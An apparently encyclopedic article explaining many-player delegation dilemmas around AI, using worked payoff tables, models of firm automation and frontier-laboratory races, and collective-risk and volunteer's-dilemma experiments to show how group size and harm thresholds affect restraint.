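# Many-player delegation dilemmas: when holding back from AI alone, or in small groups, makes a difference

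## What is a many-player delegation dilemma?

In a many-player delegation dilemma, each of several decision-makers, such as firms, states or individuals, gains by handing work or decisions to artificial intelligence, but all of them would be better off if they all handed over less. Whoever delegates gets the benefit, while much of the harm falls on others through lost income, lost skill, weaker oversight or a higher risk of accidents. Economists and game theorists have long studied overfishing and arms races in the same way. Work applying the idea to AI is recent, and much of it is still theoretical.

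For example, the American financial technology company Block announced in February 2026 that it would cut about 4,000 jobs, nearly half its staff. Its head, Jack Dorsey, credited the company's AI tools and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year, Fortune (2026) reported. In a letter quoted by Fast Company, he wrote that he preferred to act on his own terms rather than be "forced into it reactively". AI may not be the only reason for the cuts. According to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026), Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged.

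A competitor whose staff still answer customers and check suspicious payments must decide whether to give that work to AI or hold back, knowing that every rival has the same choice. The principal is the firm, state or person making such a choice. Delegation means letting an AI system take over a task or decision that a human previously handled or at least checked. Restraint means delegating less, or developing AI more slowly, than would best serve the principal's private interest.

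### Thirteen firms

Suppose there are thirteen equal firms, and each either delegates or doesn't. A firm that delegates saves 0.2. Its delegating also costs the group 0.6, spread equally, so that each of the thirteen (the delegating firm included) bears 0.6/13, or about 0.046. The numbers are fictional. Here is how one firm fares, measured against a world in which nobody delegates:

| Other firms that delegate | Result if this firm holds back | Result if this firm delegates |
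|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.154 |
| 6 | −0.277 | −0.123 |
| 12 | −0.554 | −0.400 |

In every row, a firm does 0.154 better by delegating, which is the saving of 0.2 minus its share of the harm it causes. Delegating is therefore what game theorists call a dominant strategy, a choice that is best whatever the others do. So all thirteen firms delegate, and each ends up with 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, when each would have had 0 if none had delegated.

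That outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own. A Nash equilibrium doesn't require dominant strategies. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, for example, but a driver would switch to the left if all the others did. In the thirteen-firm game, a firm would delegate even if the other twelve all held back.

If no more than four firms delegate, each of them is better off than if none did (with four, 0.2 minus four times 0.046 leaves about 0.015). Once a fifth delegates, even the delegators are worse off than if no firm had delegated. The first firms to delegate can therefore report real gains, and their accounts will not show the other firms' losses.

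Restraint is a contribution to a public good, a benefit that reaches everyone whether or not they contributed. A firm that holds back gives up 0.2 and spares the group a loss of 0.6, but its own share of that benefit is only 0.046. The other twelve firms get the rest. Those that keep delegating are free riding, which means they benefit from others' restraint without holding back themselves. The economist Mancur Olson built his theory of collective action on the temptation to free ride. He expected it to grow with the size of the group, as Hila (2026) recounts in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*.

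The example follows the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), where the shared harm is lost sales. A worker who loses her job to AI spends less, and because she bought from the whole industry, her former employer bears only a small part of the loss. To get the example's invented figures, suppose her wage was 1 and AI does her job for 0.8, so the firm saves 0.2, while the industry loses 0.6 in sales.

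The general condition is short. Write *s* for the saving, ℓ for the whole harm and *N* for the number of firms. There is a dilemma of this all-or-nothing kind when

ℓ/*N* < *s* < ℓ

that is, when the saving exceeds the firm's own slice of the harm but falls short of the whole. With 0.046, 0.2 and 0.6 the example sits comfortably inside. It also assumes that each further delegating firm adds the same amount of harm, which need not be so where the harm starts at a threshold or a single defector is enough to cause it.

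Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that talking cannot help. Even if all thirteen managers met, agreed on the diagnosis and promised to hold back, each would still earn 0.154 more by breaking the promise unless something enforced it. This conclusion holds for a game that the firms play once, choosing simultaneously, but real competitors meet again every quarter. Hila points to the computer tournaments of the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which the strategy of repaying cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection did well over repeated rounds. Hila also points to Elinor Ostrom's field studies, in which people who could talk to each other cooperated far more than Olson's theory predicts. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, replies that repetition sustains cooperation only if the players are patient, the game has no foreseeable end, and everyone can see what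 everyone else does. He thinks that competing firms don't meet these conditions. He may be right, but that depends on the industry, and the table above cannot settle it.

Whether a given case is a dilemma depends on the payoffs. Delegation can also benefit everyone, and then restraint merely throws the benefit away.

The parameters that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use as an illustration do not meet the condition. AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and they recover 30% of the income they lose. The saving is then 0.7 of a wage and the harm 0.35, so if automation were equally easy for every task, all firms would profit by automating everything, though their workers would not. A milder problem returns when each further task is harder to automate than the last. In a very competitive market, firms then automate twice as much as would maximise their joint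 profits. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, competing firms would automate too little, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that in past waves of displacement workers' pay fell instead.

Some experimental evidence suggests that delegating to AI can benefit others. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people bargained over coloured chips in groups of three, with an AI system that could advise them, comment on their offers or play for them. When players let the system play, it made offers that were better for both sides, and the surplus of counterparts who played without help rose by 21.6%. Yet only 19% of participants liked that arrangement best, while 44% preferred the adviser, so if anything, these people delegated too little.

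Zhu and colleagues caution against generalising from their single stylised game. It matters especially that the researchers supplied the AI system and the players could not make it tougher. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) consider what might happen if players could. A negotiator who is less desperate for a deal gets better terms, so each principal has a reason to choose an agent (an AI system that carries out plans on its own from general instructions) that is slow to agree. If all principals do this, deals that would have suited everyone may fall through. Hadfield and Koh present this as a possibility and do not estimate the size of the effect. A review, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), describes both experiments in which delegating to an agent raised cooperation in public-goods games and several problems with AI systems as autonomous delegates.

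### What the shared cost might be

Lost consumer demand is the easiest of the proposed costs to model mathematically, but it is harder to find in the data. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia early in 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Block is therefore an outlier, at least so far, and the demand trap is still mainly a forecast.

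A second candidate is human skill and knowledge. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) start from the observation that people who work something out for themselves usually learn both what to do in their own case and a little about how such cases work in general. The general knowledge spreads to others. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), an appraisal of their model, gives the example of a physician whose effort on a difficult diagnosis helps the patient and also adds something to medical knowledge. If AI delivers the diagnosis, the physician saves the effort and the patient is no worse off, quite possibly better, but the small addition to medical knowledge is lost. Over time, shared knowledge shrinks, and the AI's advice gets worse because it draws on that knowledge.

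In the model's extreme case, general knowledge disappears entirely. This happens only if the AI's advice is accurate enough and people sharply cut their own effort in response. It would not happen if physicians kept thinking hard while using AI. As early signs, Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and on the parts of Wikipedia that ChatGPT can replace. Those studies show that people contribute less in public, which is far from showing that knowledge has collapsed. Unlike in the thirteen-firm example, much of the cost falls on people who come later and have no say in the choice.

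The third is accident risk. A bank that stops checking its AI system's payments saves the checkers' salaries, while customers and other banks may bear part of the damage when something goes wrong. The fourth, citizens' bargaining power, is the hardest to measure, and the most ambitious argument concerns it.

### Firms, states and individuals

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its own institutions without any AI system rebelling. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, officials and audiences. They think this need matters more than the steering, and that hardly anyone notices it because institutions have always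 needed people. AI that does the same jobs better and more cheaply would remove the need, and people would also lose much of their power to steer.

Competition drives the handover to AI. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision is slower and more expensive to run than one that doesn't, so investors move their money to its competitors. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, so AI takes them over sooner. Similarly, a government that keeps humans in charge of defence or economic planning risks falling behind rivals that don't. AI could also give governments cheaper administration and officials who never refuse an order. It can offer individuals patience, tutoring and company that other people may not give them, and once enough of social life runs through AI, people who don't use it miss part of that life.

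Each player gives up leverage. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and therefore less on their consent. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could ignore its voters in the same way. People also can't count on one institution to fix the problems in another. If the state pays an income to everyone who loses their job to AI, those people will depend on the state at a time when it depends less on them.

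This is a stronger claim than anything in the thirteen-firm game, where a firm that holds back loses 0.154 but carries on. In the account of Kulveit and colleagues, those who do not resist eventually displace those who do, so even a principal willing to accept the loss from holding back may end up with no influence.

Each step of the argument is plausible, but there are many steps. The argument relies on incentives and historical parallels, doesn't specify payoffs, and leaves open how fast any of this would happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios take uninterrupted technological progress for granted. This objection applies mainly to the final step, permanent disempowerment, since a payroll department can face a delegation dilemma with the AI systems it already has.

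Firms, states and individuals differ in ways that matter for restraint. A government can, in principle, bind all the firms under it to the same rule. States have no authority above them that can hold them to their promises, so they may arm even when all of them prefer peace, a point Dasdan takes from the political scientist Robert Jervis. A state is a player when it automates its own army or tax office, but it also writes the rules for everyone else inside its borders. Individuals are the most numerous players and mostly do not bargain at all. Hila models them as users who either check an AI system's answers or save time by accepting them. If nearly everyone accepts the answers, the common standard of what counts as checked declines, and careful users live with the lower standard too. He proposes norms and institutions that make checking a commitment to others. His paper is theoretical and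 does not measure how many users behave this way.

### Delegating to AI and racing to build it

Delegating to AI is different from racing to build stronger AI, though public debate often treats them as the same thing. A hospital delegates when it lets software read its scans, while a laboratory races when it tries to train a more capable model before a rival does. For a laboratory, restraint means developing more slowly.

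They are connected, though. AI laboratories are principals themselves, since they delegate part of their own programming and research to AI systems, which may speed up the race. They also supply the tools everyone else uses to delegate. A cheaper or more capable model increases the savings from delegating for thousands of firms at once, including many for which delegating was not profitable before, and their fees help finance the next model.

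Dasdan treats competition between firms and the race between developers as two separate cases and claims that both have the same structure: several players, a choice that harms others, a private advantage in making it whatever the others do, a better outcome if all abstain, and no easy means of enforcement. Even if he is right, the cases could differ enormously in the size of the payoffs, the number of players, and how well the players can watch each other. He also uses different evidence for each. For firms, he cites working hours, which have fallen far less than John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 although productivity has risen about eightfold. For the race, he cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. We can infer little from drone use about whether an insurer will keep its claims staff, or from working hours about whether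 a laboratory would pause. If every laboratory stopped training new models, Block could still use the tools it has, and its competitors would still have to decide whether to do the same.

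## How does the number of competitors change the incentive to hold back?

Thousands of firms could hand their customer service to AI, but only a handful of laboratories can train the most advanced models. Mancur Olson's theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) suggests this difference should matter a great deal, because each contributor to a shared benefit receives a smaller share of it in a larger group. Dasdan traces a similar point to the economist Thomas Schelling: as the group grows, a player benefits less from holding back, while the temptation to stop doing so stays the same.

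With thirteen firms, a firm that held back gave up 0.2 and got back only 0.046. If there were only two firms, it would get back 0.3, more than it gave up.

The main results of most models of AI competition are consistent with Olson's argument. But the two-firm calculation assumes that the firms split a fixed amount of harm between them. Without that assumption, the number of competitors can matter much less, and in some models extra competitors make everyone more careful.

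### From one firm to many

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas derive the size effect for firms that replace workers with AI. Write *w* for what a firm pays a worker to do a task and *c* for what AI costs to do it. Automating the task saves *s* = *w* − *c*. The displaced worker recovers a fraction η of her lost income, from a new job or from benefits, and she used to spend a fraction λ of her income on the industry's products. So the industry loses sales worth

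ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*

All *N* firms produce the same amount and sell at the same price, so each receives 1/*N* of the industry's revenue and bears ℓ/*N* of the loss. If every task is equally easy to automate, a firm automates when *s* is greater than ℓ/*N*. Rearranging gives a critical number of firms:

*N*\* = ℓ/*s*

At or below this number no firm automates, and above it they all do. In the thirteen-firm example, *N*\* is 0.6/0.2 = 3. Here is the same example with different numbers of firms:

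| Number of firms | A firm's own share of the harm | Its gain from delegating | Result for each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.300 | −0.100 | 0 (nobody delegates) |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 (nobody delegates) |
| 4 | 0.150 | +0.050 | −0.4 (all delegate) |
| 13 | 0.046 | +0.154 | −0.4 (all delegate) |
| 100 | 0.006 | +0.194 | −0.4 (all delegate) |

With three firms, each does equally well whether it holds back or delegates to AI, and in the model a tied firm holds back. With four, every firm delegates. Adding more competitors doesn't change the result for each firm, but it strengthens the incentive to delegate, so a fine or tax would have to be larger to offset it.

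The critical number falls as AI gets cheaper, so an industry with few enough firms to avoid the trap today may fall into it later. If AI did the job for 0.65 of the wage instead of 0.8, the saving would be 0.35 and *N*\* would drop to about 1.7, so even two firms would fall into the trap.

In practice, some tasks are harder to automate than others. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore add a cost that rises with α, the fraction of tasks the firm has already automated. Automating slightly more then brings the firm

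*s* − ℓ/*N* − *k*α

per task, where *k* measures how quickly the difficulty grows. The firm continues until this reaches zero, at α = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*. If the firms decided together, they would count the whole of ℓ and stop at (*s* − ℓ)/*k*. The difference between the two is the excess automation:

ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*

This formula applies only if *s* exceeds ℓ and neither rate reaches 100%. The thirteen-firm example fails the first condition because the saving of 0.2 is smaller than the harm of 0.6. In that example, the firms would do best as a group by automating nothing, so any automation is excess. If *k* is 0.4, each firm would automate about 38% of its tasks when there are thirteen firms, 12.5% when there are four, and none when there are three.

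Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative parameters, a saving of 0.7 of a wage and a harm of 0.35, meet the condition. With *k* at 1, a single firm automates 35% of its tasks. Each firm automates 52.5% when there are two firms, 58% when there are three, 67% when there are thirteen, and 70% when there are a very large number. Going from one firm to two produces half of the possible excess, and a third firm brings the total to two thirds. Most of the damage in this model therefore occurs with only three competitors, although Olson's argument is usually a warning about large groups.

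Judged by firms' profits, a monopolist doesn't over-automate, because it has no rivals to bear part of the lost sales and so counts all of them. It still automates 35% of its tasks, stopping where the saving on the next one no longer covers the lost sales and the trouble of switching. A planner who also cared about workers' incomes would automate less, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that this additional gap is the same size for one firm as for a hundred. But the monopolist counts all the lost sales only if its workers buy from it. If a dominant insurer lays off its claims staff, most of the money they stop spending would have gone to landlords and supermarkets, whose losses don't appear in the insurer's accounts. A monopoly also creates other familiar problems.

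Better AI widens the gap between a monopolist's incentive to hold back and that of a firm with competitors. If AI raises output as well as cutting costs, a firm that automates more than its rivals also takes some of their customers, a gain that isn't available to a monopolist. When several equal firms all try this, none gains market share, but each automates more than it otherwise would.

The dilemma can also affect how many firms enter a market. Suppose three firms share a market where all tasks are equally easy to automate, and a fourth considers entering. If it did, all four would automate, profits would fall, and it might not recover the cost of entering. So it stays out, and the three incumbents keep both their staff and their profits. This protection disappears when each further task is harder to automate than the last, because profits then fall gradually instead of all at once. Hemenway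 Falk and Tsoukalas tested a range of values for that case, and entry raised the number of firms above *N*\* in over 94% of the combinations that met their conditions.

If they are right, the trap should be worst in fragmented industries with very capable AI, where profits should fall while layoffs mount. They suggest looking for this in customer support, software services and the back offices of banks, but concede that there have not yet been enough layoffs for it to show up.

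### Laboratories racing for a prize

Laboratories hurry because they gain an advantage by reaching more capable AI before their rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research on more capable AI. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Throughout this period, safety research gets 5% of the computing power, and each laboratory chooses a fixed share for capability research.

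Arriving early improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a given rival by 2.5. But a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the prospects of all of them. With the values Gan uses, going slower reduces the danger because safety research has more time to accumulate before each new level of capability.

Suppose a laboratory is asked to take one month longer. Gan calculates how much safer that month would have to make the world before the laboratory agreed, and calls this the hurdle. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period, so a hurdle of 5% means that the extra month must cut this sum by 0.05. For a common rule, one limit that binds every competitor, the hurdle is only 0.25%, the monthly rate at which the laboratories discount future income. For a laboratory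 that decides for itself, it is

*N* × (*r* + κπ(*N* − 1)/*N*)

Here *r* is the discount rate, κ is how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. The bracketed term is the value to the laboratory of arriving a month earlier. It is multiplied by *N* because the laboratory counts only 1/*N* of the danger its own speed adds, so the reduction in danger has to be *N* times as large before the laboratory gains from waiting.

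| Laboratories | Value to one laboratory of arriving a month earlier | Hurdle for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 2.75% | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

The second column, which follows from the formula, hardly changes. Adding a fourth laboratory doesn't make being early more valuable. Almost all of the rise in the hurdle comes from multiplying by *N*, which reflects Olson's point that each member's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows.

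The 95% is the maximum, since safety research takes the other 5%, so adding a fifth laboratory doesn't change it. The 50% is an input, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three laboratories would settle there. He took the 75% probability of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. We therefore can't use the model to estimate how dangerous three laboratories are, but it does imply that if three behave this way, two would be a good deal slower and four would go as fast as they could.

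### Harms that do not shrink when more people share them

Multiplying by *N* depends on an odd assumption in this version of the model, which is that the industry's total danger stays constant for a given share of research, however many laboratories there are. When a third laboratory opens, each of the first two becomes less dangerous. Gan assumes this to isolate the strategic effect, and doesn't claim that it describes how much danger a new laboratory would actually add.

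He also works out the case where each laboratory adds the same danger however many others there are. The multiplier then stays at three, and his formula gives a hurdle of 7.5% for two laboratories, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three, each additional competitor makes every laboratory slightly more willing to wait, because the prize becomes a smaller share of what the industry has to lose.

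For accidents, the second version seems more realistic, because a laboratory's models don't become safer when another laboratory opens. In Gan's calculations for one to five laboratories, the total danger still rises with each additional laboratory, even where each has less reason to hurry.

The same distinction applies to delegation. Firms split a given loss of sales among them, but not a loss of shared knowledge. If medical knowledge shrinks, every hospital is worse off, and opening another hospital doesn't reduce the loss for the others.

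Suppose each act of delegation saves the delegator 0.2 and harms every participant, including the delegator, by 0.046, whether the group has thirteen members or a hundred. The delegator's net gain is 0.154 in both groups, so nobody is more tempted in the larger one. But the total harm done to save that 0.2 rises from 0.6 in the group of thirteen to 4.6 in the group of a hundred. If the harm to each participant were above 0.2, nobody would delegate in a group of any size. How much of the harm falls on the person delegating is therefore more useful to know than the number of participants.

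### Other models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reaches the usual conclusion with a different model, in which each team has a level of ability and can gain speed by giving up safety. The team with the highest ability minus safety builds the first AI, and its safety level is the probability that no disaster follows.

In a race where no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning but makes disaster more likely if it wins. Each of *n* equal teams has a one-in-*n* chance of winning, so the added risk of disaster affects a team's choice less as *n* grows. If each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and ability varies over the same range as safety, two teams choose a safety level of one half and five teams choose one fifth, which raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 80%.

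Adding teams can have the opposite effect if each team knows its own ability but not that of the others. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Suppose a rival's success is half as bad as a disaster. If ability varies over the same range as safety, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 56% to 72%, by the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. If ability varies over a range five times as wide, the same change lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. So more teams are safer here only when skill matters much more than recklessness, in which case the risk is already low.

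In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) consider firms with limited resources competing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread across more firms, a larger share goes to speed. They also find that above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

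This critical number also affects which policies help. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number. With few firms, extra resources may make the race safer because firms have more left over for safety, according to UChicago News. A limit on computing power could therefore help in a crowded industry but do harm in a concentrated one.

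One of these three economists had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In the model of Polborn (2025), the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. His opening example is the American and German atomic bomb programmes in 1942, when each had to fear that the other would finish first. Only the most reckless player determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. His solo and joint models give opposite results, so we should be suspicious of any general rule about the number of competitors. In these models, however, a second competitor does create a problem that a single developer doesn't have.

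### Competitors that meet again

In all of these models, the players choose only once. Economists usually use a price cartel to show how group size affects competitors that meet repeatedly. Suppose *N* firms keep prices high and share a profit of 1 per period equally, so each gets 1/*N*. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one period, but this starts a price war, and no firm earns anything from then on.

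Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. Keeping to the agreement forever is worth (1/*N*)/(1 − δ), and breaking it is worth 1. The cartel therefore holds if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*N*

To sustain a cartel, two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5, three firms 0.67 and ten firms 0.9. At an interest rate of 2% a quarter, the discount factor is about 0.98, which is enough for around fifty firms, so impatience alone would break up few cartels. Slow detection is a bigger problem. If rivals need a year to notice undercutting, the limit drops to thirteen firms, and if they need three years, to four.

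An agreement to hold back is easier to sustain in the delegation dilemma than in a price cartel. If one of the thirteen firms breaks the agreement, it gains 0.154 for one period. If all the others then delegate too, it loses 0.4 in every later period. It will therefore keep the agreement if its discount factor is at least 0.28. With four firms the threshold would be 0.11, and even with an unlimited number it never exceeds one third. A firm that delegates saves only its own costs, whereas a firm that breaks a price cartel captures everyone's profit, so the temptation to break a cartel grows with the number of firms.

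On these figures, the need for patience is hardly an obstacle to restraint, even in a large industry. The harder problem is punishing defectors. Each of the other twelve firms loses 0.046 when one firm defects, but would lose 0.4 if they punished it by delegating too. They may prefer not to punish it, and the defector may expect this.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas raise further objections. Automation is an internal decision that rivals can't easily observe, and the more firms there are, the harder it is to spot one that stops holding back. Automation is also largely irreversible, so retaliation cannot undo it. How visible it is depends on how a firm does it. Block announced its cuts in public, but a firm that simply stops replacing people who leave may go unnoticed for years. Small numbers make observation easier, but other things do too. Dasdan notes that the communities that managed shared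 resources successfully in Elinor Ostrom's work had small groups, clear boundaries, ways to monitor one another and penalties that grew with repeated offences.

Even two competitors who watch each other closely may not hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety improves at a steady rate in the background. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

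If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing can't last, and in the remaining equilibrium the leader waits for safety or its rival to catch up. In between, both patterns are possible, so two identical pairs of firms could behave in opposite ways. Patience and faster progress on safety both favour waiting. But even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop, racing remains possible unless the risk is high enough.

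Secrecy makes waiting harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose new capabilities stay hidden until release. The longer the delay before release, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts, and the more it gains by going ahead instead of waiting.

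## Does the harm build up gradually, start at a threshold, or need only one defector?

In the thirteen-firm game, each firm that delegates adds 0.6 to the group's loss, so each firm that holds back reduces that loss by 0.6, however many others delegate. Other harms may not add up so evenly. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, found that the way risk falls as contributions rise strongly affects whether a group can cooperate.

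Suppose thirteen hospitals can each save 0.2 by letting AI read their scans without a radiologist. If radiologists publish their difficult cases, each hospital that stops employing them leaves doctors elsewhere slightly less well informed, so the harm is additive, as in the thirteen-firm game. If the hospitals share a training course that closes unless at least eight of them send trainees, the harm starts at a threshold. If they all use the same software, one hospital that still checks the software's answers can warn the others about faults. If they share a record system, a single faulty, unsupervised AI system could corrupt it for everyone.

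The last three cases differ only in whether eight, one or all thirteen hospitals have to hold back. In the additive case, a hospital that holds back alone still reduces the harm, but in the others its restraint may save everyone or achieve nothing, depending on what the rest do.

### When a minimum number must hold back

The training course is a threshold public good, a shared benefit that exists only if at least a given number of players contribute. Suppose that each hospital loses 0.6 if the course closes, because nobody can step in when the software fails. Measured against a world in which all thirteen hold back, one hospital fares like this:

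| Other hospitals that hold back | Result if this hospital holds back | Result if this hospital delegates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| 7 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 8 to 12 | 0 | +0.2 |

If all thirteen delegate, each ends up with −0.4, as in the additive game. But delegating is no longer best in every row. When seven others hold back, this hospital is pivotal: its choice decides whether the course survives. By delegating, it would then save 0.2 and lose 0.6, whereas a firm in the additive game would save the same 0.2 and lose only 0.046.

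Two kinds of equilibrium are possible when every hospital makes a definite choice, a pattern that Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal analysed in 1984. In one, no hospital holds back, because a single hospital cannot keep the course open. In the other, exactly eight hold back, because each of the eight would lose by leaving and none of the other five would gain by joining.

The second kind is better for everyone but hard to reach. There are 1,287 ways to choose which eight of the thirteen hospitals hold back, and each hospital prefers those in which it is among the five that delegate. A hospital that doesn't know what the others will do should hold back only if it thinks the chance that exactly seven others will hold back is above one third (0.2 divided by 0.6). If the other twelve decide independently, each with the same probability of holding back, that chance is never above 23%. So without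 some agreement on which hospitals hold back, none of them will.

Talking can help here, unlike in the thirteen-firm game. If eight hospitals promise to keep sending trainees and believe each other, a hospital that breaks its promise hurts itself.

### Collective-risk experiments

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) studies whether groups reach a target when everyone suffers if they miss it. In the version most relevant here, six players each start with 40 units of money and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reaches 120, they keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, they have a 90% chance of losing it.

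A player who pays 2 every round keeps 20 if the group succeeds, while one who pays nothing in a group that fails keeps 4 on average. Yet *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) reports that only five of Milinski and colleagues' ten groups reached the target, compared with 8 of 12 human groups in its own experiment. Most groups that faced a lower risk failed, which makes sense because at a risk of 50% a player who pays nothing can expect to keep 20 even if the group fails.

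*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested groups of ten students who couldn't talk to each other. The students first proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, neither of which was binding. Each student could then buy up to ten poker chips for the group at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid each member €0.05, but if the group bought fewer than 150, each member lost €15. Eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided it.

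The result was very different when the threshold was uncertain. In twenty further groups, it could be anywhere between 100 and 200, and a spinning wheel set it after the students had bought their chips. Sixteen groups bought too few chips to have any chance of reaching it. The other four had at most a 20% chance, and they all failed too. These students pledged slightly more than those who knew the threshold, but their groups bought only about half as many chips.

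Uncertainty about the threshold weakens a student's incentive to buy chips. With a known threshold of 150, a student who buys no chips instead of fifteen saves €6 but costs himself and everyone else €15 each. When the threshold can lie anywhere between 100 and 200, the game becomes additive again, because each chip beyond the hundredth makes the disaster only one percentage point less likely. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the €0.05 that every chip pays, but an expensive chip costs €1. The group as a whole gains €2 from the same chip.

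How narrow must the range be? An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the payment of €0.05, and reduces the expected loss by €15 divided by the width of the range. Contributing therefore pays if the width is no more than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this dividing line with ten groups at each of five widths:

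| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably describe the same groups. If so, only the three middle rows are new evidence. Those three rows fit the prediction well, though six of the ten groups just inside the line still ran some risk of disaster.

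Better information can help a group that starts out uncertain about the threshold, but it may need to be precise. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play a ten-round game. For most of them, the threshold could lie anywhere between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it was within 10% of $120. They contributed more and avoided disaster more often, though not reliably. Learning that it was within 30% of $120 didn't have this effect.

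This is discouraging for AI, because nobody knows to within anything like 10% how many hospitals must keep training radiologists, or at what point human oversight might break down. Nobody knows the probabilities of the possible thresholds either, and *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* describes an experiment in which groups did particularly badly without that information. An uncertain threshold may still be better than none, since Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that people contribute more when they know some threshold exists.

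### When one volunteer is enough

Suppose all thirteen hospitals use the same software and only one of them needs to check it. This is a volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985. Each hospital wants the software checked but would prefer that another hospital do it. If one hospital is known to be checking, the others don't need to. If the hospitals are all alike and have no way to choose which one will check, each may volunteer with some probability *p*.

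Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, derives this probability. Write *b* for what each player gains if anyone volunteers and *c* for what volunteering costs. A volunteer gets *b* − *c* for certain. A player who doesn't volunteer gets *b* only if at least one of the other *N* − 1 does. A player will leave the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same:

*b* − *c* = *b* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N*−1))

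Solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N*−1))

If the cost of volunteering is a quarter of the benefit, each player volunteers with a probability of 75% in a group of two and 14% in a group of ten. The chance that nobody volunteers rises from 6% to 21%. A player is indifferent between volunteering and staying out only if the chance that none of the *others* volunteers is exactly *c*/*b*, here 25%, whatever the size of the group. The chance that nobody at all volunteers is this 25% times the player's own probability of staying out, which is 25% with two players and 86% with ten.

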